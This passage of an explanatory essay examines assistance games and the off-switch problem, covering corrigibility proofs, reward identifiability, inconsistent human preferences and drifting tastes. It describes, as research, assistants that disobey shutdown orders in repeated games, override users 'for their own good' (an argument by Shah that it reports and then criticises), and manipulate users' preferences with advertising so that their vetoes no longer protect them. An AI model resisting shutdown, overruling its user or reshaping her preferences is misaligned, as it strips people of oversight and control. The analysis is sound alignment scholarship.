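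Milli and colleagues show that learning alone does not end obedience. An assistant with the right model obeys a perfectly rational user forever, even when it knows θ exactly. Obedience declines because the user makes mistakes or because the model is wrong. Yudkowsky's objection is most serious when the model is wrong, since the assistant may then be ignoring correct orders.

An assistant can hold firmly to an outdated conclusion. Suppose the hotel user is right 90% of the time and has ordered quiet hotels 20 more times than central ones. The odds that she prefers quiet are then about 10¹⁹ to 1. If her tastes change, which the model doesn't allow for, the assistant will override her next 19 orders for a central hotel, treating each as a slip.

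### Overruling users for their own good

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a fully informed assistant might not let its user switch it off, and he doesn't see this as a fault. If an angry toddler wishes its parents were dead, he argues, parents who acted on the wish would be doing something plainly bad for the toddler. In a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, he calls such an assistant "aligned but not corrigible". (A corrigible machine lets people correct it or shut it down.)

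He also expects an assistant with high stakes and plenty of time to keep learning for a long time. For an assistant with billions of years to act, a thousand years spent learning one fact about human preferences would be worthwhile if that fact had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

Milli and colleagues' first theorem supports him, since with a correct model the expected advantage of an assistant that sometimes disobeys is never negative. But his argument depends on the model being correct. When features were missing in their simulations, the assistant could obey the user less and also get her less reward. The assistant can't easily tell whether the user is mistaken or its own model is wrong, because in both cases her orders don't fit its estimate of what she wants. If she complains, it may attribute the complaint to error too.

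Shah acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify the range of possible preferences correctly, or how people's behaviour reflects them, and that assistance games may leave little room for error on either. But he doubts that a small mistake would lead to catastrophe, because a machine would have abundant evidence that people don't want to be killed. That evidence makes the worst outcomes less likely, but it doesn't help with preferences that people show less often or less clearly.

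Designers could also make the assistant obey shutdown instructions regardless of what it has learned. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the rest of its task only to break ties. No gain on the task could then justify evading shutdown. This would protect a user whose assistant has the wrong model of her tastes, but the assistant would obey an accidental press as readily as a deliberate one, so the toddler in the self-driving car could stop it on a motorway.

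### The off-switch game, repeated

In the original off-switch game, shutting down ends a game that was about to end anyway. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* changes this and two other assumptions, one at a time. In their version, the assistant can take one of several actions, propose any of them to the user, or do nothing for a round. It can also propose a conditional plan that sets out what it will do after each possible reply. The user can tell it to shut down but can't force it to.

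The first change is that the game is repeated. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and there are two actions, a, worth −1 each time, and b, worth +1. The assistant proposes a, and the user tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that a is bad, but b might still be good, and 99 rounds remain. If it thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on and asking about b is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. So it disobeys the shutdown order, doing nothing for the rest of the round and then proposing b, even though the user has made no mistake.

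Freedman and Gleave's fix is to let the user reply "wait", meaning the assistant should drop this proposal but stay on. A rational user would then say "shut down" only if the assistant had nothing better to offer, so the assistant would have no reason to refuse.

But the repair is sensitive to user error. Suppose that when b is good, the user says "wait" 95% of the time but panics and says "shut down" the other 5%. After a shutdown order, the assistant still thinks there is a 4.8% chance that b is good. If it can rely on her answer about b, staying on to ask is worth about 4.7 units, still more than 0. When a question is free and many rounds remain, even a small chance that the order was a mistake gives the assistant a reason to disobey it.

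The second assumption that Freedman and Gleave relax concerns user error. They argue that users err more in longer games, because people find it hard to judge a plan with many steps and branches. If a user misreads each step 2% of the time, and one misreading is enough to make her verdict wrong, she will misjudge a 20-step plan about a third of the time, which is above the 31% error rate at which the less confident hotel assistant stopped asking. Designers could keep the assistant obedient by making it believe that she never errs, but it would then treat her approval of a subtly harmful plan as proof that the plan was good.

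Freedman and Gleave suggest asking people to judge only what they can judge well. The user could approve only plans in which the assistant asks before every small action, a property she can check at a glance. Each question would then be simple enough for her to answer reliably.

This repair conflicts with the third assumption, that answering is free. The number of questions grows in proportion to the game's length. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. An assistant that takes the user's time into account will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave don't think this clearly counts as a failure, because the assistant would still shut down if the user told it to.

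In each case, a small, realistic change breaks the guarantee, and they warn against relying on such proofs for real systems. But they note that the failures are often mild, because their disobedient assistants mostly pause, gather more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the user has just rejected. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and call for research on how much harm an almost corrigible machine could do.

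The 100-round game fits this description, since the assistant stays on but never takes action a again. The outcome is mild because doing nothing for a round is harmless and because the assistant learns the right lesson from her refusal. Russell's reply to Yudkowsky also depends on waiting being harmless. In the simulations with missing features, the assistant could not wait and learned the wrong lesson, and it could leave its user worse off than if it had obeyed.

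## Whether irrational behaviour makes the inferred reward arbitrary

Every learning assistant described so far was given a rule, possibly a wrong one, for how a user's preferences produce her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an assistant could learn if it had to infer both its user's preferences and how irrational she is. They prove that her behaviour would then fit any preferences.

### Five explanations of one habit

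One model divides a person into a reward and a planner. The reward R represents what she wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, so it contains her skill, habits and blunders. It produces her behaviour π from her reward, p(R) = π, and the assistant has to infer both p and R from π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant knows π completely, so it can predict what the user will do in every situation and more data wouldn't help. It still can't find R, because any reward, however strange, fits everything she does when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

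The user in the earlier example refuses every restaurant she has never visited, and we assume here that she would enjoy many of them. The table lists this explanation, the intended one, with four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it | What an assistant acting in her place would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | good food | well, but habit keeps her from new places | book good new places too |
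| Indifferent | nothing | follows her habits regardless | anything |
| Greedy | to do exactly what she does | perfectly | copy her, refusals included |
| Anti-greedy | to avoid exactly what she does | fails every time | anything she wouldn't do |
| Reversed | bad food | picks the opposite of what she wants, apart from the same habit | book the worst places |

The reversed explanation works because its two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative, so −p with reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with reward R.

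Even a perfectly rational user's choices leave some ambiguity about what she wants. If she always stays at the same hotel, the assistant can't tell whether she goes for the breakfast or the pool, but it can find out by watching her in a town where no hotel has both. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover a reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes that choices have the Boltzmann form. Watching a user in other towns can't distinguish one who wants good food from one who wants bad food and always does the opposite of what she wants, since both make the same choice everywhere.

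An assistant that can't tell whether the user's reward is R or −R has no policy that is safe under both. Measured by R, its shortfall under R is the gap between its result and the best possible one, and its shortfall under −R is the gap between its result and the worst. The two gaps add up to the whole distance from worst to best, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

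### Why the simplest explanation may be a wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, isn't enough for the assistant to infer the user's reward. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations need only a few lines more than that program, so they are among the simplest. The reversed explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the intended one, so those two are about equally complex. Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Designing a language that makes the intended explanation short would require knowing that explanation beforehand.

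Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe how large each mistake is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and thousands like it. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so the explanation would contain facts about the person judging as well as the user.

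They call this last claim a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the case. The intended explanation could be very long and still be the shortest program for her behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. If people act on wants and habits, the shortest program that generates their behaviour may be one that contains those wants and habits. Similar degenerate explanations exist in physics, where a complete list of everything that happens, plus laws that do nothing, fits all the evidence. Few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. But a physicist who divides the world wrongly into laws and starting conditions can still predict every event, while an assistant that divides a person's behaviour wrongly into wants and habits will serve the wrong wants.

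None of this helps with the reversed explanation, whose complexity stays close to that of the intended one whether or not the conjecture is true. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, which takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three simplest degenerate pairs, but an explanation that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest could still meet the requirement.

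### What a possible reversal does to the off switch

To calculate the effect on deference, suppose the assistant gives probability p to the intended explanation and 1 − p to its reversal. (From here on, p is this probability, not the planner.) Let U be a plan's value under the intended reward, so its value under the reversal is −U. As before, G is the expected gain from good plans and L the expected loss from bad ones, both measured by the intended reward. The user makes no mistakes by that reward, so she approves the plan if U is positive. Under the reversal she still approves it if U is positive, because both explanations describe the same behaviour.

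If the assistant waits for her, the good plans go ahead, and their average contribution is G under one explanation and −G under the other. Its three options are therefore worth:

- waiting: pG − (1 − p)G = (2p − 1)G
- acting: p(G − L) − (1 − p)(G − L) = (2p − 1)(G − L)
- switching itself off: 0

If p is above 1/2, the factor 2p − 1 is positive, and subtracting the best alternative from the value of waiting gives

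Δ = (2p − 1) × min(G, L)

When p is at least 1/2, Δ is the incentive to defer to a perfectly rational user, multiplied by 2p − 1. It shrinks steadily as p falls and reaches zero at p = 1/2. Below 1/2, the formula changes to Δ = (2p − 1) × max(G, L), which is negative. The assistant then believes that the plans the user stops are probably the ones that would have helped her.

| Probability of the intended explanation | Δ, hotels worth −40 to 60 | Δ, hotels worth −10 to 90 | What the assistant does |
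|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 0.50 | asks |
| 90% | 6.4 | 0.40 | asks |
| 75% | 4.0 | 0.25 | asks |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | has no preference |
| 40% | −3.6 | −8.1 | drops the plan |

An assistant with p = 0.4 that could ask and then decide for itself would book exactly the hotels she refuses.

When p is above 1/2, doubt about a reversal, unlike noise, multiplies the value of every option by the same number, 2p − 1. The assistant therefore makes the same choice as one that is sure of the intended explanation, though with less at stake. If the user gives a wrong answer with fixed probability ε, the earlier formula becomes (2p − 1)(min(G, L) − ε(G + L)), which changes sign at the same ε as before, so the assistant tolerates the same error rate. The doubt matters when asking carries a penalty that doesn't depend on the user's preferences. If designers subtract 3 units for every message, the assistant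 asks about the hotels worth between −40 and 60 only if p is above about 69%.

If these are the only two explanations, the ambiguity removes the incentive to defer only if nothing favours the intended explanation over its reversal. Her behaviour alone can't favour it, because both explanations give the same probability to everything she does. By Bayes' rule, p therefore stays the same however long the assistant observes her.

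A preference for simplicity might move p a little, but nobody knows in which direction. A standard rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the reversal needs one more bit than the intended explanation, p is 2/3 and the assistant keeps a third of its incentive. With ten more bits, p is 99.9%. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits only the size of the difference in program length, and in some programming languages the reversal may be shorter.

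The indifferent and greedy explanations do less damage to the off switch. Under the indifferent explanation, every option is worth the same, so giving that explanation some weight only shrinks Δ further. Under the greedy one, whatever the user decides is right by definition, so the assistant has good reason to let her decide, though it can never do better for her than she would do herself. Under the anti-greedy one, whatever she decides is wrong by definition, so any probability the assistant gives that explanation counts against letting her decide, just as the reversal does.

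### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without proving a theorem. He describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which the assistant has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He considers even this version wide open.

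Christiano argues that if the aim is to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and a perfect model leads to perfect imitation. To do better than the expert, the machine must know which parts of the behaviour to discard, which requires a model of the expert's mistakes. Accuracy can't be used to choose that model, because the intended and the reversed explanations are equally accurate. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He also doubts that the question of what a person is optimising has a good answer. The most principled answer for the human brain might be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hoping to help people is looking for.

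An assistant only needs to think that its user's verdicts are more likely right than wrong to have a reason to keep asking her, but to overrule her well it has to know which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. If Christiano is right, designers should expect it to be easier to give an assistant an incentive to ask than good judgement about when to stop asking.

Christiano accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks inferring a reward from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another but probably can't for designing a city or running a company. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommended routes improved on earlier ones by 16–24% on a measure of overall route quality.

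### Assuming what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they infer what someone wants, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what a person should have done given what she wants. They suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer preferences.

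In the Boltzmann formula, a user with reward U and noise β behaves exactly like one with reward −U and noise −β, so the usual requirement that β can't be negative rules out the reversed reward. This only assumes that people choose what they want more often than its opposite, which few would dispute.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, set a limit on how far each person they observe falls short of the best possible result, instead of using a formula for errors. They keep every reward under which she stays within that limit. Suppose a user books quiet hotels 80% of the time and central ones 20%, and the limit is a quarter of the attainable reward. They would keep the reward for quiet hotels, under which she loses 20%, and rule out the reversed reward, for central hotels, under which she loses 80%.

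Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of surviving rewards, and that with enough variety the set can shrink towards the right rewards even if nobody acts nearly optimally. But everyone must share the same reward, which is reasonable for people demonstrating a task and less so for personal tastes. The assumed limits on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal must also be true. If the user prefers central hotels but books quiet ones out of habit, the method discards her real preference. A reward that values all hotels equally always survives, because every choice is optimal under it, so the method needs further rules to choose among the remaining rewards.

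Partial reversals are harder to rule out than complete ones. The user who refuses new restaurants may choose well everywhere else, so assuming that she mostly gets what she wants doesn't settle whether she refuses out of dislike or habit. Suppose a new restaurant is worth −2 to her if she refuses out of dislike and +2 if she refuses out of habit, and the assistant assigns probability q to dislike. Booking one despite her refusals has an expected value of 2 − 4q, so the assistant overrules her if q is below 1/2. No number of refusals will change q. The assistant's response to a particular habit can therefore depend entirely on an assumption about that habit.

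Known patterns in human error help with some of these cases. Almost everyone would agree that a person's social security number has nothing to do with the value of chocolate. Once designers assume this, any effect the number has on what a person will pay must be a mistake. Comparing buyers with different numbers shows how much the number shifts the price they will pay, but not what the chocolate is worth to any of them, because none of the numbers gives the unbiased price.

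Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity from the risk that the assumptions are false. They think no model of how people act on their preferences will ever be completely accurate, except possibly in very narrow domains, so any assumption that removes the ambiguity will introduce some error.

### Evidence of several kinds

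An assistant could also ask the user whether her refusals are a habit, but her answers are behaviour, so a complete description of π already includes them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions changes people's judgements of their own values. Her answers help only if the assistant assumes something about when people report their wants accurately. Each further source of evidence also requires assumptions, though these may be easier to accept for some sources than for others.

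The assistant might look at how the user reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They would need to know what the parts of the program represent, though, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

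Economists have worked on the related question of how much choices reveal about wants and beliefs together. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a case with 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each. Behaviour supplies 30 independent numbers, while the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and her impatience add up to 431. Extra assumptions have to make up the difference. If the economist knows her beliefs, her impatience, and the reward of one action in every situation, her choices determine the remaining rewards exactly. If the rewards assumed for that action are wrong, the model will still fit her past choices perfectly, but its predictions may fail when circumstances change.

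When people's goals are known, their choices can reveal their beliefs in the same way. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Given some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, where they serve shows how likely they think each serve is to succeed.

Two other papers from 2026 recover both wants and beliefs, including mistaken beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people for whom paying attention is costly. In its simplest case, an economist can recover one part of their utility and the cost of attention without knowing their prior beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. How much of the remaining utility the economist can recover depends on whether the prior beliefs are known. Once all of the utility is known, the economist can infer the beliefs from the choices.

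*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses a person's choices between options with certain outcomes to infer what she values, up to rescaling. It then uses her choices between a gamble and a sure thing to infer the spread of beliefs she reaches after receiving information. Neither her choices from pairs of options nor her preferences about which menu to choose from determine every part of the model on their own. Together they determine how closely she scrutinises information, whereas menu preferences alone give only a lower limit.

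This would help an assistant. If it knew that a user refuses a hotel because she wrongly believes it is noisy, it could correct her belief and ask again, instead of concluding that she dislikes the hotel. These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because both models assume that people choose what is best for them given what they know and the effort of finding out more. That assumption excludes the reversed explanation. The proofs also assume that the exact choice probabilities are known, but a real assistant would have to estimate them from a limited number of choices.

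### When the assistant can change the behaviour it learns from

So far the assistant has only observed its user. An assistant that can also influence her has a further problem, because her policy π describes what she would do in every situation, including those in which someone has deceived or drugged her.

Armstrong's forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* builds this into the assistance game. The assistant can start with a manipulative move, such as a trick or effective propaganda. If it does, the user pursues one reward for the rest of the game, and otherwise she pursues another. The assistant knows this in advance and has to decide what her behaviour means.

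The assistant could conclude that the manipulation made the user irrational and that her original reward is still the true one. That is the sensible interpretation, but it requires an assumption about which influences corrupt a person, and the assistant can't infer that from behaviour alone. It could also conclude that she has a single reward that depends on what happened at the start, and that she pursues it rationally throughout. Under that interpretation the assistant is only learning her preferences, but in practice it is choosing them, and it will choose whichever are easier to satisfy.

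The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows that even slight doubt about what a user really wants can make it worthwhile for an assistant to change her preferences. Their comparison can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose the assistant can find its user quiet hotels, which she likes, worth 60 in total. An advertising campaign would make her book central hotels, worth 90 by her new tastes and 50 by her old ones. If the assistant gives probability ε to the new bookings showing what she really wants, the campaign is worth 90ε + 50(1 − ε), which exceeds 60 when ε is above 25%. If the central hotels were worth 59 by her old tastes, 3.3% would be enough. After the campaign she would approve of the central hotels, so the off switch would not protect her.

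If the user is irrational to begin with, the assistant would gain by overriding her behaviour so that she pursued her original reward perfectly, even if it had no doubts about that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as the darker side of Milli and colleagues' finding that a helpful assistant sometimes disobeys. Their model has no notion of self-determination that would count against overriding her.

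Armstrong suggests that the user's first move might help, since she could use it to tell the assistant which of the two rewards she endorses. To do that, she would have to know that manipulation was possible and have a way to express a preference about her own future preferences.

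## Users without one consistent set of preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle concerns a user whose reward the assistant can't identify, but some users may have no single reward. In the formula for Δ, U is a plan's value to the user. If her choices don't follow one scale of value, U has no definite size and perhaps no definite sign. How much this matters depends first on how inconsistent people are, which economists have measured.

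### Testing choices for consistency

Suppose a user has 120 to spend on meals and museum tickets in each of two cities. In the first city a meal costs 20 and a ticket 10, and she buys five meals and two tickets. In the second city the prices are reversed, and she buys two meals and five tickets. In each city, the basket she bought in the other would have cost only 90. Her choice in the first city therefore suggests that she prefers the first basket, while her choice in the second suggests the opposite. No utility function on which more is better fits both choices.

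The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out every such circle, however long. A circle breaks the axiom if she could have afforded the next basket at every step and would have had money left over at one or more of them. A person's choices obey GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

Almost everyone breaks the axiom occasionally, so economists also measure by how much. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they shrink every budget on paper by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the example, this happens at 75% of the budget, when the other basket costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so her index is 0.75. Economists usually take this to mean that she wasted at most a quarter of her money. An index of 1 means that no shrinking was necessary.

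In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011) gave 25 such problems to each subject, recruited from a panel representing Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each problem the subject divided a sum between risky assets. The average index was 0.881, which corresponds to a waste of up to 12%. About 45% of the subjects scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency. The researchers also simulated people with a fixed utility function and small random disturbances, and concluded that many subjects' violations were small enough to be accidental errors.

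An earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley produced a higher average, 0.954, even though a larger and richer set of budgets gave those subjects more chances to contradict themselves. Results from university laboratories may therefore overstate how consistent the general public is. In the Dutch sample, older subjects wasted up to 5.1 percentage points more than younger ones, and people on low incomes up to 3.3 points more than people on high incomes. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. That is a correlation, but it suggests the index measures more than how well people handle an unfamiliar task.

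### What a high score leaves out

If a user's index is 0.88, there is a utility function under which any better option she passed up would have cost at least 88% of her budget. This is encouraging for the off switch, because hotel users whose mistakes fell on close calls kept their veto much longer than users who erred at random.

However, the waste is measured in money, and 12% of a budget may matter a great deal to some people. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, also questions interpreting the index as waste and shows that a person with less stable preferences than another can score as more rational.

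The two cities show how that might happen. Suppose the user's tastes really changed on the journey, from food to museums, and she bought what she wanted in both places. She wasted nothing, yet her index is 0.75. Now suppose her tastes changed from museums to food, so she buys two meals and eight tickets in the first city, then eight meals and two tickets in the second. Neither basket was affordable in the other city, so her index is 1. Her tastes changed in both cases, but the change lowers her index only when the prices in the two cities make her purchases inconsistent with a single set of preferences.

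The index also can't detect a consistent habit that works against the user. Choi and colleagues accept any consistent preference ordering, so a user who refuses every unfamiliar restaurant could get a perfect score.

An experiment can detect choices that depend on how the options are described only if the experimenter describes the same options in different ways. Suppose a user approves a hotel when she reads that nine guests in ten recommend it, but refuses the same hotel when she reads that one guest in ten doesn't. An experiment that used only the first wording would miss this inconsistency. An assistant that asks for her approval has to choose a wording, and that choice determines her answer, so Δ has one value for each wording. To pick the wording that serves her, the assistant would already need to know whether the hotel is good for her, which is what it was supposed to learn by asking.

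### A user whose choices go round in a circle

Some inconsistencies are too regular to be random mistakes. The user in the earlier example always picks Thai over Italian, Italian over Mexican, and Mexican over Thai. Suppose the assistant assumes she has a fixed ranking, starts with no idea what it is, and expects each choice to be a mistake 10% of the time. If it sees only two of the three comparisons, its conclusion depends on which two.

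| Choices the assistant sees | Its inferred favourite (probability) | What she does in the third comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Thai over Italian, Italian over Mexican | Thai (76%) | picks Mexican over Thai |
| Italian over Mexican, Mexican over Thai | Italian (76%) | picks Thai over Italian |
| Mexican over Thai, Thai over Italian | Mexican (76%) | picks Italian over Mexican |

Once the assistant has seen all three choices, each cuisine is again equally likely to be her favourite. If she repeats the choices many times, the assistant becomes nearly certain that she has one of three rankings, but those three stay equally likely. Each of them fits two of her three choices, so if the assistant also estimates her error rate, it concludes that she makes a mistake a third of the time, even though she makes the same choices every time.

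That estimate could take away her veto. For the hotel worth between −40 and 60, the assistant defers only if she errs less than about 31% of the time. With an error rate of one third, Δ is −0.67, so it books without asking. The assistant counts the cycle in her preferences as noise because its model cannot represent one.

An assistant that always asks is not necessarily safer for her. In the off-switch game, she compares a plan with what happens if she stops it, and her approval depends on that fallback. With a table booked at the Italian restaurant, she approves a switch to Thai, but with a table at the Mexican one, she refuses it. No single comparison looks irrational, but an assistant that chooses which plans to propose, and in what order, can take her from any restaurant to any other with her approval at every step. If she will pay a small fee for each change, three changes can bring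 her back to the restaurant she started with, with less money.

### Options that she can't rank

Even a careful person can have circular preferences like these. Suppose she cares about food, price and distance, and picks whichever restaurant wins on two of the three. She ranks Thai first on food, then Italian, then Mexican. On price she ranks them Italian, Mexican, Thai, and on distance Mexican, Thai, Italian. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce her circle.

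Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model learning from the noisy choices of a user with a single utility, but they also consider a user who has several. She judges options on each utility separately. If one hotel is better than another on every utility, she picks it. If each hotel is better on at least one, she regards them as incomparable and, if allowed, picks both. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they simulate such a user with two utilities and show that an assistant can recover both from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that leave her choices the same.

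Trouble starts when someone forces her to pick one. They assume that she then weighs the two utilities against each other, with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and that w varies a little from one occasion to the next. It has mean t and variance of about τ². If hotel x beats hotel y by d₁ on the first utility and d₂ on the second, she picks x with a probability of approximately

Φ( (t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) )

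Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To an observer, she looks like a user with one utility function who makes random errors.

These errors differ from the ones that the off-switch game usually assumes. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the user always picks x if it is better by 1 on both utilities. If x is 10 units better on comfort but 8 units worse on price, its average advantage is still 1, but she picks it only 71% of the time. The noise depends on how much the two utilities conflict, so no single β describes her. If both differences are ten times larger, she still picks x 71% of the time, so she is just as erratic about large decisions as small ones. A Boltzmann user, by contrast, makes fewer mistakes as the stakes grow, and that was the best reason to think a confident assistant would go on asking.

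Benavoli and colleagues connect this to their earlier result that an assistant without uncertainty never defers to a user who makes random errors. If designers force a perfectly consistent user to rank things she can't rank, she will look error-prone, and an assistant that is certain of her utility will bypass her. They therefore argue that safety requires incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. They add that the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements has this flaw from the start, because people must pick the better of two answers. The criticism is fair, but their theorem shows only that an assistant that is certain has no incentive to defer. An uncertain one may still defer to a user who looks noisy, as it did in the earlier calculations.

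### When to ask a user with several utilities

With several utilities, each of the assistant's options has a list of values instead of one. Economists call an option dominated if another is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli and colleagues, does not specify a payoff for asking the user when neither the plan nor the fallback dominates the other. Their later paper fills this gap by having the user keep the fallback unless the plan is better on every utility.

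One paper concludes that asking a user who makes no errors is never dominated, whether or not the assistant is uncertain. This would extend the original guarantee to users with incomplete preferences, but it is false for some uncertain assistants. Suppose an assistant could book a hotel for a user who cares about comfort and price. Compared with not booking, the hotel is equally likely to be 10 better on comfort and 1 worse on price, or 1 worse on comfort and 10 better on price. She would refuse it in both cases because it is always worse on something, so asking yields 0 on both utilities. Booking without asking yields an average of 4.5 on both. Asking is therefore dominated, so the assistant has a reason to bypass a user who never errs. The published proof assumes she can pick the better value on each utility separately, but she has to accept or refuse the whole hotel.

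The result depends on what she does when she can't decide. Suppose she instead approves any plan that isn't worse on every utility. She would approve this hotel in both cases, and the assistant would lose nothing by asking. Under this rule, booking without asking never dominates asking, because she stops only hotels that are worse for her on every utility. But switching off can dominate asking. Suppose the hotel were equally likely to be 1 better on comfort and 10 worse on price, or 10 worse on comfort and 1 better on price. She would approve it in both cases and lose 4.5 on each utility on average, so an assistant acting for her would drop the plan.

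The same pattern appeared with over-cautious and lenient users. When doing nothing is harmless, a designer who cares about the off switch should therefore prefer the rule under which the user approves in doubtful cases, although it lets through more plans that she can't rank against the status quo. A better design would let her say that she can't decide and ask for a cheaper or more comfortable alternative.

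Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant learning several utilities to be more uncertain than one learning a single utility, and so to defer more often. That is plausible, since there is more to learn. But in the example above, booking looked better on both utilities because the assistant was uncertain which one the hotel favoured.

### Doubt about whether there is a utility function

An assistant in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function the user has, but it is usually certain that she has one. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this assumption is a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for these values, so nobody can find them by gathering more data.

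If a Bayesian assistant starts out certain that the cyclic user has a ranking, it can't learn that she has none, however long it watches her. It divides its belief among rankings that are all wrong. If it also considered the hypothesis that her preferences are cyclic, it would predict her choices perfectly, but it still couldn't determine which restaurant to book, because a cycle has no best option. It would need a separate rule for what counts as helping her.

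Spizzirri argues that representing a user with several utility functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. An assistant can keep track of many values without ranking them, but when it has to act, it must weigh them, choose arbitrarily, or leave each decision to a person, which he thinks doesn't scale.

An advocate of assistance games can answer part of this. The assistant only needs to know which trade-offs this user would accept, not the correct weights for liberty and equality, and she may have fairly stable views on those trade-offs even if no philosopher could justify them. The Dutch experiment gives this some support for choices about money, where many people were close to consistent. It didn't test conflicts between moral values, so it gives little reassurance about them. Leaving decisions to a person is also the behaviour that the off-switch game was meant to produce, but the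 assistant would then ask too many questions, like the household robot that asks before touching each cushion.

### Preferences that change

Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their analysis, so their user has all her utilities at once. Tastes that change over time affect deference differently. If the assistant asks the user in January about a hotel for July, her answer reflects her tastes in January, which may have changed by the time she stays there.

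Let U be the hotel's value by her July tastes and V its value by her January tastes. Suppose both have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. She makes no mistakes, so she approves if V is positive. If μ is at least 0, the incentive to defer is

Δ = ρσ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At ρ = 1 this is the incentive to defer to a perfectly rational user. As ρ falls, it declines in a straight line. If the assistant's estimate μ equals its doubt σ, the assistant stops asking when ρ drops below 0.66. If μ is half of σ, the limit is 0.44, and if μ is twice σ, it is 0.84. A user who is rational at every moment can therefore lose her veto simply because her tastes drift.

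This result assumes that the assistant's reward depends on her July tastes. If it depends on her January tastes instead, her answer in January is right by definition, and the assistant always has a reason to ask. The designer's choice between the two therefore determines whether she stays in control, and her behaviour cannot show which choice is right.

The assistant may also affect how her tastes change. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must get consent before each action. Over time, users come to trust it and agree to things they would never have approved without that relationship, partly because trusting users are easier to assist.

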